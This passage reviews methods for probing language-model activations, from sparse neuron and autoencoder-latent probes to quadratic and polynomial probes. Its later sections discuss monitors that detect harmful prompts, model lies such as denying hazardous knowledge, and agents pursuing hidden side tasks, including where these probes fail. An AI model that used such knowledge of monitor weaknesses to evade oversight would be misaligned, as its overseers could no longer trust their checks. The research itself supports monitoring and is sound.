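The choice of neurons was much less stable. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and chose again, two sets shared on average only 45% to 69% of their combined neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 chosen neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside the set.

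The L1 penalty explains much of this. If two neurons always have the same output and the probe needs a total weight of 2, then the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all have the same penalty, so which one the probe learns depends on small chance variations in the data. A penalty on squared weights would be 4, 2 and 4, so it favors spreading the weight evenly. When Cavus and colleagues used this penalty instead, at most a quarter of the neurons chosen with L1 remained among the top neurons. The probes show that a few neurons are enough to predict hallucination, but not that the model stores the information in these particular neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the chosen neurons and searching again to find the alternatives.

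### What the probe can still work out

A probe on one neuron can only set a threshold, so it adds almost no inference. A probe on several neurons can add a little more, because it can combine them. Suppose a model has separate neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer player", each with output 1 or 0. A 3-sparse probe can find living female soccer players by testing whether the sum exceeds 2.5, even if the model never combined the three facts. The probe's performance would jump between k = 1 and k = 3, just as it does when polysemantic neurons jointly store one feature.

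In the agreement example, a sparse probe works only if some neuron already combines a and b, but that neuron need not compute agreement itself. Suppose three ReLU neurons output max(0, a + b), max(0, a) and max(0, b). The first is positive only when both facts hold. Subtracting the other two from it gives a score that separates agreement from disagreement.

Many newer models, including Llama and Gemma, use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums after passing one of them through a nonlinearity. A single gated neuron can compute whether a and b agree. For example, it can output b·g(2a), where g(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Since g(x) has the same sign as x, the output is positive when a and b have the same sign and negative when their signs differ.

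| a | b | Agree? | Three ReLU neurons | One gated neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 0 | 1.76 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | 0 | 0.24 |
| +1 | −1 | no | −1 | −1.76 |
| −1 | +1 | no | −1 | −0.24 |

A 1-sparse probe with a threshold at zero reads the answer from the gated neuron, and the predictor does the whole comparison. With the ReLU neurons, a threshold at −0.5 also gives the answer, but the predictor computes only "both" and the probe does the rest of the comparison.

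This contribution grows with k, because a weighted sum of enough neurons that respond to accidental mixtures of facts can approximate combinations that the predictor never computed for any purpose. Success with one to three neurons is therefore much better evidence that the predictor did the computation itself than the 90% accuracy on false statements, which took about a thousand neurons.

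## Reading from sparse-autoencoder features

A probe on a few neurons depends on which combinations of facts the predictor's neurons happen to respond to. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a different set of units, its latents, and researchers hope that each will correspond to one concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the standard equations. With h as the activation vector, they are

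f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a long list f of latent values, and the nonlinearity σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder has one direction per latent. It multiplies each direction by its latent's value and sums the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping few latents active. The original design uses ReLU for σ and penalizes the sum of the latent values (an L1 penalty). A TopK SAE instead keeps a fixed number of the largest values, and a JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The average number of active latents is the SAE's L0.

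### From latents to a probe

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, train their probes as follows:

1. Run the predictor on each labelled prompt and record the activations at the last token.
2. Encode the activations with an existing SAE.
3. Keep the k latents with the largest difference of class means.
4. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on those k latents.

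All the nonlinearity before the final score is in step 2, and the labels are used only in steps 3 and 4, so they can't change what makes a latent active.

A probe on one latent is no more powerful than a linear probe. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a single weighted sum of the activations is large enough, which is exactly the kind of test a linear probe makes. The class goes beyond linear probes only when it combines latents. In the agreement example, suppose that u and v are perpendicular, have length 1 and don't overlap with r. An SAE could then have these two latents:

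both true = max(0, a + b − 1)

both false = max(0, −a − b − 1)

The two latents sum to 1 when the facts agree and 0 when they don't, but neither latent alone is enough to tell whether they agree. TopK latents are a partial exception, because whether one is active also depends on how large the others are.

### A benchmark of 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes improve on ordinary methods. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence implies another and whether an athlete plays a particular sport. Most of their experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and published JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. Each SAE probe used 16 or 128 latents. They compared these probes with five baselines on the original activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions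 of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and small multilayer networks.

The main test, called the "quiver of arrows", measures the benefit of adding SAE probes to the baselines. For each task, one researcher picks the baseline with the best AUROC on validation data and records its AUROC on test data. A second researcher does the same but can also choose from the SAE probes. The benefit is the second researcher's test score minus the first's.

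With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the second researcher picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the test score because validation scores are noisy. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The second researcher picks the SAE probe and loses 0.02 on test. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that offering several SAE probes makes such mistakes more likely. But when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, the baseline also did better.

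The experiments did not show SAE probes doing better than linear probes when labels are scarce or unreliable. An advantage might be expected because choosing 16 latents out of 16,384 takes about 180 bits, as calculated earlier, while a linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights to fit.

| Condition | What varied | Test | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows | No average gain |
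| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver of arrows | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | Altered test prompts on 8 tasks | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two tests compared fixed methods because the validation data no longer resembled the test data, which made validation scores a poor guide for choosing a method. One likely reason for the result with scarce data is that the logistic regression penalized large weights, which already limited its flexibility.

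One covariate-shift failure had a clear cause. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not activate on the French phrase at all. They also tried removing latents that a language model judged irrelevant. This raised the AUROC on two of three tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it.

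The results held up on Llama-3.1-8B in every condition they repeated, though they did not repeat the covariate-shift condition. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

This is strong evidence against using SAE probes as a general replacement for linear ones, but much weaker evidence about how well they read nonlinearly stored knowledge. Among the baselines, logistic regression most often had the best test score, ahead of the boosted trees and multilayer networks, so a linear probe probably missed little on most of these tasks. If the tasks contained few nonlinearly stored facts, they could hardly show whether SAE probes are better at reading them.

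### Where SAE latents helped

In an earlier study at Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues (2024) found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text (max-pooling), rather than only its value at the last token. This suits latents because one that fires on a single suspicious phrase keeps its full value however long the text is. The baseline max-pooled each coordinate of the activations, which makes much less sense because those coordinates don't mean anything individually.

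Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 tasks. Max-pooling raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6% against baselines that read only the last token. They then added an attention probe to the baselines. It has two trained vectors, q and v, and its score is

score = w₁(v·h₁) + w₂(v·h₂) + …

where hₜ is the activation vector at token t. The weights wₜ are positive, add up to 1 and are larger for tokens with a higher q·hₜ. Once both sides could choose between the last token and the whole text, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from reading more tokens.

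The most favourable result for SAE probes comes from OpenAI. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE with 512,000 latents for GPT-4o on 136 billion tokens, then on another 7.7 billion tokens of chat. They probed for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes, typically on about 1,000 latents, outperformed probes on the original activations. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes for monitoring when there is no spare compute to run the model again.

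The raw-activation probes they describe used the last token, a maximum over tokens or an average, but none learned which tokens to attend to. Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that a probe that learned this would have narrowed the gap. Some gap may have remained, since this SAE was trained on far more data than most.

When running the model again was practical, Tillman and Mossing preferred "prompted probing". They asked the model whether the passage contained, say, violence, and then trained a linear probe on the resulting activations. This needed fewer labelled examples and generalized well. However, a positive result may mean only that the model worked out the answer after being asked.

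SAE latents also did better on mislabelled examples. One latent in Kantamneni and colleagues' largest SAE fired on ungrammatical text, and its output often differed from the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled for grammaticality. Many of the disputed sentences, such as "He will can go", were plainly ungrammatical despite their labels. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those examples, the single latent matched the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and that probe did considerably better than logistic regression. This makes sense because the SAE was trained without the labels, so the latent couldn't learn their errors. Across all examples, the three methods were about equally accurate, and logistic regression also identified many of the mislabelled sentences.

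### Absorption

A latent can seem to track a concept but fail to activate on some clear examples of it. One cause is what Chanin and colleagues call absorption, which occurs when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S. Suppose the predictor stores "starts with S" along a direction s and "this word is *short*" along a perpendicular direction t, both of length 1. The activations for "short" are then s + t, while those for another S word include s but not t.

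| | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| General latent is active on | all S words | all S words except "short" |
| General latent's decoder direction | s | s |
| Specific latent is active on | "short" | "short" |
| Specific latent's decoder direction | t | s + t |
| Latents needed for "short" | 2 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, but the one with absorption uses fewer active latents, so training for sparsity favours it. The encoder can keep the general latent off for "short" by computing the weighted sum (s − t)·h, which is 0 for that word and 1 for most other S words.

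Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. The general feature was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features occurred only with the general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both. This reduced the average number of active latents per input for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25.

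The same thing happens in Gemma-2-2B. One latent in layer 3 identified words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to other letters, far more than removing any other latent did. This effect disappeared if the "starts with S" component was first removed from that latent's direction. The model therefore still had and used the first-letter information, but the SAE had moved it to a different latent.

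Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in SAEs with more latents or fewer active at once. No latent matched the linear probe at identifying first letters. The measure used probably undercounts absorption, because it counts a case only when the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest.

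A k-sparse probe can recover from absorption by including the specific latents, but it may need one for every absorbed word. If a word never occurs in the training data, the probe can't learn that that word's latent matters. An ordinary linear probe doesn't have this problem, because the direction s is still in the activations.

Absorption also makes it harder to interpret how accuracy changes with k. When a probe on neurons improves steadily as k grows, this suggests that the predictor itself spreads the information across neurons, but with latents the dictionary may have caused the spread. In one SAE, separate latents responded to words starting with lowercase "l" and words starting with uppercase "L", so the score for "starts with L" jumped when the probe could use both.

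The best L0 is also less clear than either study alone suggests. Chanin and colleagues found that single latents identified first letters best with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Sparser SAEs missed too many examples, while denser ones produced too many false positives. Kantamneni and colleagues got their best probes from the SAEs with the highest L0. These results are compatible because a probe on many latents can use some latents to correct another's false positives.

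### Massive activations

Language models produce unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often including the first. These massive activations help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention regardless of their content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the activations in the middle layers of ten models.

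A TopK SAE can reconstruct this dominant direction in many ways. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and an activation has size c along it. One latent with decoder direction (1, 0) and value c reconstructs it exactly. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with value c/1.2, also do, because their second coordinates cancel. A TopK SAE limits how many latents are active but not how large their values are, so it can use either solution if both latents fit within that limit. An L1 penalty would be lower for the single latent, whose value is c, than for the pair, whose values add up to about 1.67c.

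Setting one latent of the pair to zero breaks the cancellation and leaves an error of about 0.67c in the second coordinate. Since c is huge, this error badly damages the model's predictions, and the latent looks important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by this damage and compared SAEs trained from different random starting points. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. SAEs trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty did not have this problem.

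Massive activations also hide reconstruction errors. If the dominant direction accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside that direction ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, about 890 times the unexplained share of the total. Delisle and Tan fixed both problems by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in another SAE from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

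The fix made almost no difference to probing. They trained sparse probes on four text classification tasks with eight models. They chose latents by mutual information with the labels and averaged each latent over up to 64 tokens. The table gives average accuracy in percent for five of the models.

| Model | 20 random latents | Best latent | Best 20 | Best 20 after the fix | Best 100 | Linear probe on all activations |
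|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47.8 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 74.8 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.8 | 56.4 | 78.8 | 79.7 | 82.6 | 83.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.5 | 58.2 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 83.3 | 86.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46.7 | 58.2 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1 | 62.7 | 79.8 | 80.1 | 83.9 | 86.4 |

With 20 latents, the fix changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in all eight models. The dominant direction carries little information about these tasks. A probe that used only that direction was right about 39% of the time, and removing it from the activations changed the linear probe's accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Using the labels to choose latents therefore avoids most of the problem, which mainly affects researchers who choose latents by their importance to the model.

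A probe may still fail because of the hidden reconstruction error. Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, and a fact stored in the unexplained part may have no latent. Even a probe on 100 latents scored one to four points below the linear probe in all eight models.

### What a matching latent shows

A single latent that matches a concept is strong evidence that the predictor stores the concept. The latent can do no more inference than a linear probe, and it leaves little room for memorization because the labels are used only to choose one latent from the dictionary. By the same counting as for 16 latents, the chance that any of 131,072 latents is active on exactly the positive examples is at most one in eight with 20 coin-flip labels, and below 2⁻⁸² with 100.

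It is therefore easy to rule out luck, but not misleading patterns in the dataset. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, one latent had an AUROC of at least 0.988 on each of three news topics, apparently because it tracked the length of the text. Another distinguished human from AI writing with an AUROC of 0.82 by responding mainly to punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. Checking what else activates a latent can expose such cases. The same check works for a linear probe, and the researchers also found the punctuation problem that way.

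A latent with a clear meaning doesn't show that the predictor learned anything either. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a finding by Heap and colleagues (2025) that SAEs trained on random networks also produce interpretable latents. The untrained-network control described earlier is therefore just as useful here, with a separate SAE trained on the untrained copy.

A missing latent is much weaker evidence. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, only 44% to 68% of all latents had a close match in an SAE trained from another random start, even after the fix. They cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the subspaces latents span mostly recur, although individual latents often don't. A concept may therefore have its own latent in one dictionary and be split among several in another.

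When an SAE probe fails, a researcher can look for the cause by training a linear probe on the original activations h and another on the reconstruction ĥ. If only the first works, the SAE has lost the information. If both work, the information is probably spread over more latents than the sparse probe could use. If neither works, the fact may be absent or stored nonlinearly, and a different kind of dictionary might help.

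### Dictionaries with quadratic latents

Bilinear autoencoders put the nonlinear features into the dictionary itself. In the version studied by Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each latent multiplies two weighted sums of the activations:

fⱼ = (lⱼ·h)(rⱼ·h)

In the agreement example, with the same simplifications as before, a latent with l = u and r = v has the value ab, so a probe on this one latent answers the question.

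Reading a single fact is harder because replacing h with −h changes the sign of both weighted sums and leaves their product unchanged. For example, a latent with l = r = u gives a² = 1 whether a is true or false. The latent can still recover a if r is a direction along which the activations are nearly constant, since it then multiplies a by a nearly constant value.

A bilinear autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of coordinates of h, rather than h itself as an ordinary SAE does. In the main experiments, on Qwen3-0.6B, h had 1,024 coordinates, which give 524,800 different products. Training doesn't require listing these products, because the reconstruction error depends on the overlap between each pair of latents, which is (lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ) for latents i and j.

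Weighted sums of these latents can describe curved shapes. For example, the points on a circle around the origin satisfy

(p·h)² + (q·h)² = constant

where p and q are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the plane of the circle. Dooms and Gauderis added a step that groups latents that tend to work together, then inspected about 50 of the resulting groups. Most concepts looked linear, but roughly half of the groups showed some additional nonlinear structure. The first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, and different senses of "new" formed a triangle. They found these shapes from the autoencoder's weights alone, without labels, but picked the most interesting ones to display.

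Autoencoders trained from different random starts were more than 99% similar by a measure that compares their whole reconstructions. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 44% to 68% for ordinary SAEs, which concerns individual latents.

A latent for ab would be weaker evidence about the predictor than an ordinary latent for a, because the autoencoder does the multiplication. With 16,384 latents for 524,800 products, training has to favour the products that help most with reconstruction, which may not be the ones the predictor computes. Dooms and Gauderis's main experiments concern reconstruction, sparsity and geometry, so they don't show how well a sparse probe on such latents would do on labelled concepts. Their list of future work includes testing whether the predictor uses the shapes they found.

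## Quadratic and low-degree polynomial probes

A bilinear autoencoder chooses its products of weighted sums without labels. A quadratic probe learns such products from the labels, and its full form is

score = hᵀWh + w·h + c

Here h is the activation vector and W is a symmetric matrix with a weight for every pair of coordinates. The term hᵀWh multiplies each pair of activations, weights the products and adds them up. The rest of the formula is an ordinary linear probe. For Mistral-7B, W has roughly 8.4 million weights, far more than most labelled datasets can determine.

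The low-rank form replaces W with a few products of linear scores:

score = (p₁·h)(q₁·h) + … + (p_R·h)(q_R·h) + w·h + c

The rank R is the number of products. Each product adds only two weights per dimension and can compare two facts that the predictor stores linearly. Some researchers use squares, λ(u·h)², instead of products. Two squares can replace one product because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

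### Two classes with different spreads

Statistics gives a precise condition under which a linear probe isn't enough. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, apply it to activations. They assume that the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, a matrix that records how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. The logarithm of the density at h is then

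−½(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) − ½ log|Σ| + constant

The best possible score is the positive class's log density minus the negative class's, plus a constant for how common each class is. Multiplying out the brackets gives a quadratic probe with

W = −½(Σ₊⁻¹ − Σ₋⁻¹)

w = Σ₊⁻¹μ₊ − Σ₋⁻¹μ₋

If the two covariances are equal, W is zero and a linear probe is optimal. If they differ, the best probe is quadratic.

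For example, suppose the two classes are equally common and a single activation h averages zero in both, but its standard deviation is 1 in the positive class and 3 in the negative class. The score is log 3 − (4/9)h², which is positive when h lies between about −1.57 and 1.57. A linear probe has only one threshold, so it can't cut off the negative examples on both sides.

The agreement example also fits this description. Both a and b average zero whether or not they agree, so the class means carry no information. But a and b have a covariance of +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. If each reading also has independent noise with variance s², the formula gives

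score = 2ab / ((1 + s²)² − 1)

This is the product that the probe needs, even though four noisy corners are not two Gaussian distributions.

However, a difference in covariance may have nothing to do with the concept. Zhu and Khalili tested probes for harmful requests on harmful prompts from three collections and harmless prompts from one. If the training data are similarly uneven, a quadratic probe could learn that harmful prompts are more varied, which is a fact about the datasets rather than about harmfulness. Quadratic probes of rank 1, 2 and 4 were between 88.9% and 94.7% accurate in this test, at best slightly better than the linear probe, which was 92.9% accurate.

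### Parity

A fact that depends on more than two others may need a polynomial of higher degree. Lee and Kondor tested this with circular N-parity, in which 2N training points lie around a circle with alternating yes and no labels. With N = 2, the four points are the corners of the agreement example. For every N from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree N − 1 stayed at chance, while those of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995 on new points.

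A polynomial of degree k can change sign at most 2k times around the circle, and 2N alternating labels require 2N changes. A polynomial of degree N − 1 can change sign at most 2N − 2 times, so it can't fit even the training points.

With N = 8, some seventh-degree polynomial still labels 15 of the 16 points correctly. Standard training doesn't find it because, at equally spaced points, the alternating labels have zero correlation with every polynomial of degree below 8, so the best fit is a score of zero everywhere. A chance result for a low-degree probe can therefore reflect the training objective as well as what the probe can represent, as it did for the linear probe in the first section.

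### Subject-verb agreement

Lee and Kondor's main test on language models concerns grammatical agreement. In English, a singular subject takes a singular verb ("the key is") and a plural subject a plural one ("the keys are"). Whether the two agree depends on the product of the subject's number and the verb's number.

Lee and Kondor first trained 30 linear probes on the activations at single tokens, using a collection of English sentences annotated for grammar. They then applied these probes to a subject and a verb, which gave 60 scores per pair, and trained a second classifier to predict agreement from the scores. The table gives the second classifier's AUROC for three sizes of Pythia.

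| Parameters | Linear | Rank-1 product | Full quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.819 |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.930 | 0.855 |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.955 | 0.872 |

The rank-1 product beat the linear classifier by 16.8 to 20.0 points. The full quadratic scored between the two, although it can represent every rank-1 product. With 60 scores it has 1,830 second-degree terms, and it overfitted. Its training AUROC was at least 0.995 for every model, and the gap between its training and test AUROC was 5 to 11 times that of the rank-1 product.

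The linear classifier's scores are also higher than expected from the four-corner argument, possibly because singular words are more common than plural ones. If 63% of subjects and verbs are singular and the pairing is random, about three quarters of the agreeing pairs are singular, so a score that counts singular words has an AUROC of about 0.75.

Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb of every pair, matching or mismatching, from different sentences so that the classifier couldn't rely on clues about the sentence. Pythia therefore never processed the two words together and can't have checked whether they agree, so the classifier did the whole comparison. The experiment does show that Pythia stores number at each token in a form that linear probes can read.

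Labels for the separate facts also helped. When Lee and Kondor trained linear and bilinear probes directly on the two raw activation vectors, AUROC was 20 to 32 points lower than with the rank-1 product on the 60 scores. A bilinear probe on raw activations has to learn grammatical number from the agreement labels alone, whereas the two-stage method starts from probes for individual properties.

One could test whether Pythia checks subject-verb agreement by giving it whole sentences, some of them ungrammatical ("the keys is on the table"), and training a linear probe on the activations at the verb. By then the model has processed both the subject and the verb, and the probe can't compare them itself because it only computes a weighted sum.

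For monitoring, a classifier that combines two reliable probe readings is useful whether or not the model ever combined them. Lee and Kondor also trained classifiers to detect when a model wrongly complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. This is the XOR of two facts, whether the prompt is risky and whether the model refused. Using one linear probe score for each fact, a rank-1 product reached an AUROC of 0.976 and a full quadratic 0.974, compared with 0.906 for a linear classifier. The full quadratic has little room to overfit here because two inputs give it only three second-degree terms.

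### Adding one degree at a time

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built polynomial probes for this kind of monitoring. They average the residual stream over all the tokens of a prompt to get a vector z. Their truncated polynomial classifier then computes

score = w₀ + w₁·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

where k runs from 2 up to the chosen degree and r from 1 to the rank. Each degree has its own directions u and coefficients λ. They used degree 5 and rank 64, which at 4,096 dimensions comes to about a million weights. An unrestricted fifth-degree polynomial would have almost 10 quadrillion coefficients.

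Training proceeds in stages:

1. Train an ordinary linear probe and freeze it.
2. Add the second-degree terms and train only those, so that the sum of both parts predicts the labels as well as possible.
3. Freeze them as well, add the third-degree terms, and continue up to the highest degree.

As a result, each truncated version is a usable probe. Training all the terms together doesn't guarantee this, because the lower-degree terms might work only in combination with the higher ones. Training in stages is also convenient for research, since the improvement at each stage shows what one more degree adds to a fixed linear probe.

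The probe can also stop early. After each degree, it converts the score so far into a probability and stops if that probability is below a threshold τ or above 1 − τ. In an illustration from the paper, the running score for a request about making a bomb goes from −0.12 to 0.62 to 1.39 (probabilities of 0.47, 0.65 and 0.80). With τ = 0.25, the probe would stop at the third score. Early exit saves computation on easy prompts, but it can't correct a linear probe that is confidently wrong, because the probe stops before computing the higher-degree terms.

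Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts labeled for harmfulness. They probed 16 layers across four language models with up to 30 billion parameters. The polynomial probes matched or beat multilayer probes with the same number of parameters. For particular categories of harmful prompt on some models, they were up to 10% more accurate than linear probes and up to 6% more accurate than multilayer probes. With early exit, they performed about as well as the full polynomial but used only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe.

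The largest gains are not typical. At layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B, for example, all the probes, including the linear one, had F1 scores of roughly 97% to 98% on the validation data, so there was little room to improve on the linear probe.

Oldfield and colleagues also describe their probes as more interpretable than multilayer ones, because one can trace a score to particular combinations of "neurons". But the inputs are coordinates of the residual stream, which have little individual meaning, as an earlier section explained. The directions u are better candidates for interpretation.

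### Detecting lies

Harmful prompts in WildGuardMix's test set resemble those in its training set. Lie detectors usually face a harder problem, because the lies that matter may differ from the ones a researcher can collect. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested whether more flexible probes are better at detecting lies unlike those they were trained on. They trained seven types of probe, including a logistic regression and a second-degree truncated polynomial with a restricted or low-rank W. They added 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to the training data, and tested the probes on four kinds of lie from an existing benchmark.

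The table gives AUROCs about two thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-2-27B.

| Kind of lie | Mistral, linear | Mistral, quadratic | Gemma, linear | Gemma, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
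| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

On Mistral, the quadratic probe scored 0.42 and the linear probe 0.47, averaged over two depths. On Gemma, the quadratic probe scored 0.54 and the linear probe 0.49, averaged over the original activations and SAE latents. Nearly all of the quadratic probe's advantage on Gemma comes from the last kind of lie, where the linear probe scored well below chance and the quadratic probe scored about chance. On the other three kinds, both probes averaged about 0.55.

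An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe usually gave honest answers higher lie scores than lies. It had learned a pattern that distinguishes lies in the training data but is reversed when a model denies hazardous knowledge. Making the probe more flexible doesn't fix this, since the training data contains no examples of the reversal.

Another result suggests that a linear probe would be enough with the right training data. Moustafa and colleagues asked the models whether their last response was deceptive. They trained linear probes on the activations after that question, using half of each test set, and tested them on the other half. These probes averaged 0.93 on Mistral and 0.77 on Gemma. The comparison isn't exact, because the question may lead the model to work out something it hadn't represented before.

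The setup may also have put the quadratic probe at a disadvantage. Moustafa and colleagues trained their probes on individual tokens but tested them on the average activation over a whole response. A linear probe's score on the average activation equals the average of its scores on the tokens, but this isn't true of a product of two linear scores. If p·h and q·h are both +1 at one token and both −1 at the next, their product is 1 at both tokens, but the average activation gives a product of 0. The small differences between the probes also aren't reliable evidence for or against quadratic ones, because there were only 1,000 additional training examples and no significance tests.

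A covariance probe avoids the averaging problem by multiplying before it averages. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, adapted one from a design by Goodfire. At each token it joins the activations from six layers into one long vector and projects this down to a short vector x. Over all the tokens it reads, it computes the mean of x and the covariance matrix C. The score is a weighted sum of the mean and of terms of the form

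pᵀCq = average of (p·x)(q·x) − (average of p·x)(average of q·x)

In the two-token example, if x keeps both readings, this term is 1 − 0 = 1, so the probe keeps the information that averaging the activations would erase.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this probe and three others on about 153,000 labelled transcripts, then tested whether they could detect when an AI agent was pursuing a hidden side task. On Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, the covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.94 for multilayer probes and 0.89 for linear probes. On the other larger models, the AUROCs of all four probes were within 0.05 of each other.

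The gap on Kimi K3 has at least two sources. The linear and multilayer probes both read a single token, with a separate probe for each layer, so the multilayer probe's gain of 0.05 comes from its more flexible function. The covariance probe's further gain of 0.04 could come from its covariance terms or from reading more tokens and combining layers. A small transformer probe that also reads many tokens and layers also scored 0.98, which suggests that the wider input matters more than the covariance terms.

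### Networks that memorized wrong labels

In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), Ketha and Ramaswamy prove that the geometric probe from their earlier work is quadratic. They study image classifiers trained with 20% to 100% of the training labels replaced by random ones. The networks usually memorize the wrong labels and become less accurate on correctly labelled test images, but the probe often recovers the correct class from the hidden layers more accurately than the network's own output does.

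The probe works as follows:

1. Group the training activations by their labels, including the wrong ones.
2. For each group, find the subspace through the origin that captures 99% of the variation.
3. Assign a new activation vector to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with it.

If p₁, …, pₖ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span a subspace, the squared length of h's projection onto it is

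(p₁·h)² + … + (pₖ·h)²

The cosine of the angle is the length of the projection divided by the length of h. The length of h is the same for every class, so the class with the smallest angle has the largest sum of squares, which is a quadratic function of h.

The probe never receives the correct labels as such, but the corrupted ones still contain a good deal of information about them. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and 80% of the labels have been replaced at random. Of the images labelled "cat", 20% kept a correct label and another 8% received it by chance, so 28% really are cats. Each of the other nine classes makes up only 8%. The average activation of the group is

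0.2 × (average for real cats) + 0.8 × (average for all images)

The second part is the same for every group, so the differences between groups still point in the right directions. A probe that summarizes whole groups can use these differences, but one trained to fit every label also learns the errors.

Ketha and Ramaswamy then tested whether the squares were necessary by building a linear version. It has one direction per class, the main direction of variation in that class's activations, and assigns each activation to the class with the largest projection. The linear version often did better than the quadratic probe, especially when many labels were wrong, and usually beat logistic regression. They suggest that logistic regression does worse because it minimizes errors on the corrupted labels, an explanation that fits the arithmetic above.

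Copying the linear probe's class directions into the network's output layer improved the network's accuracy in many cases, with no further training. In those cases, therefore, a weighted sum of the last layer's activations was enough to extract information that the original output layer had not used.

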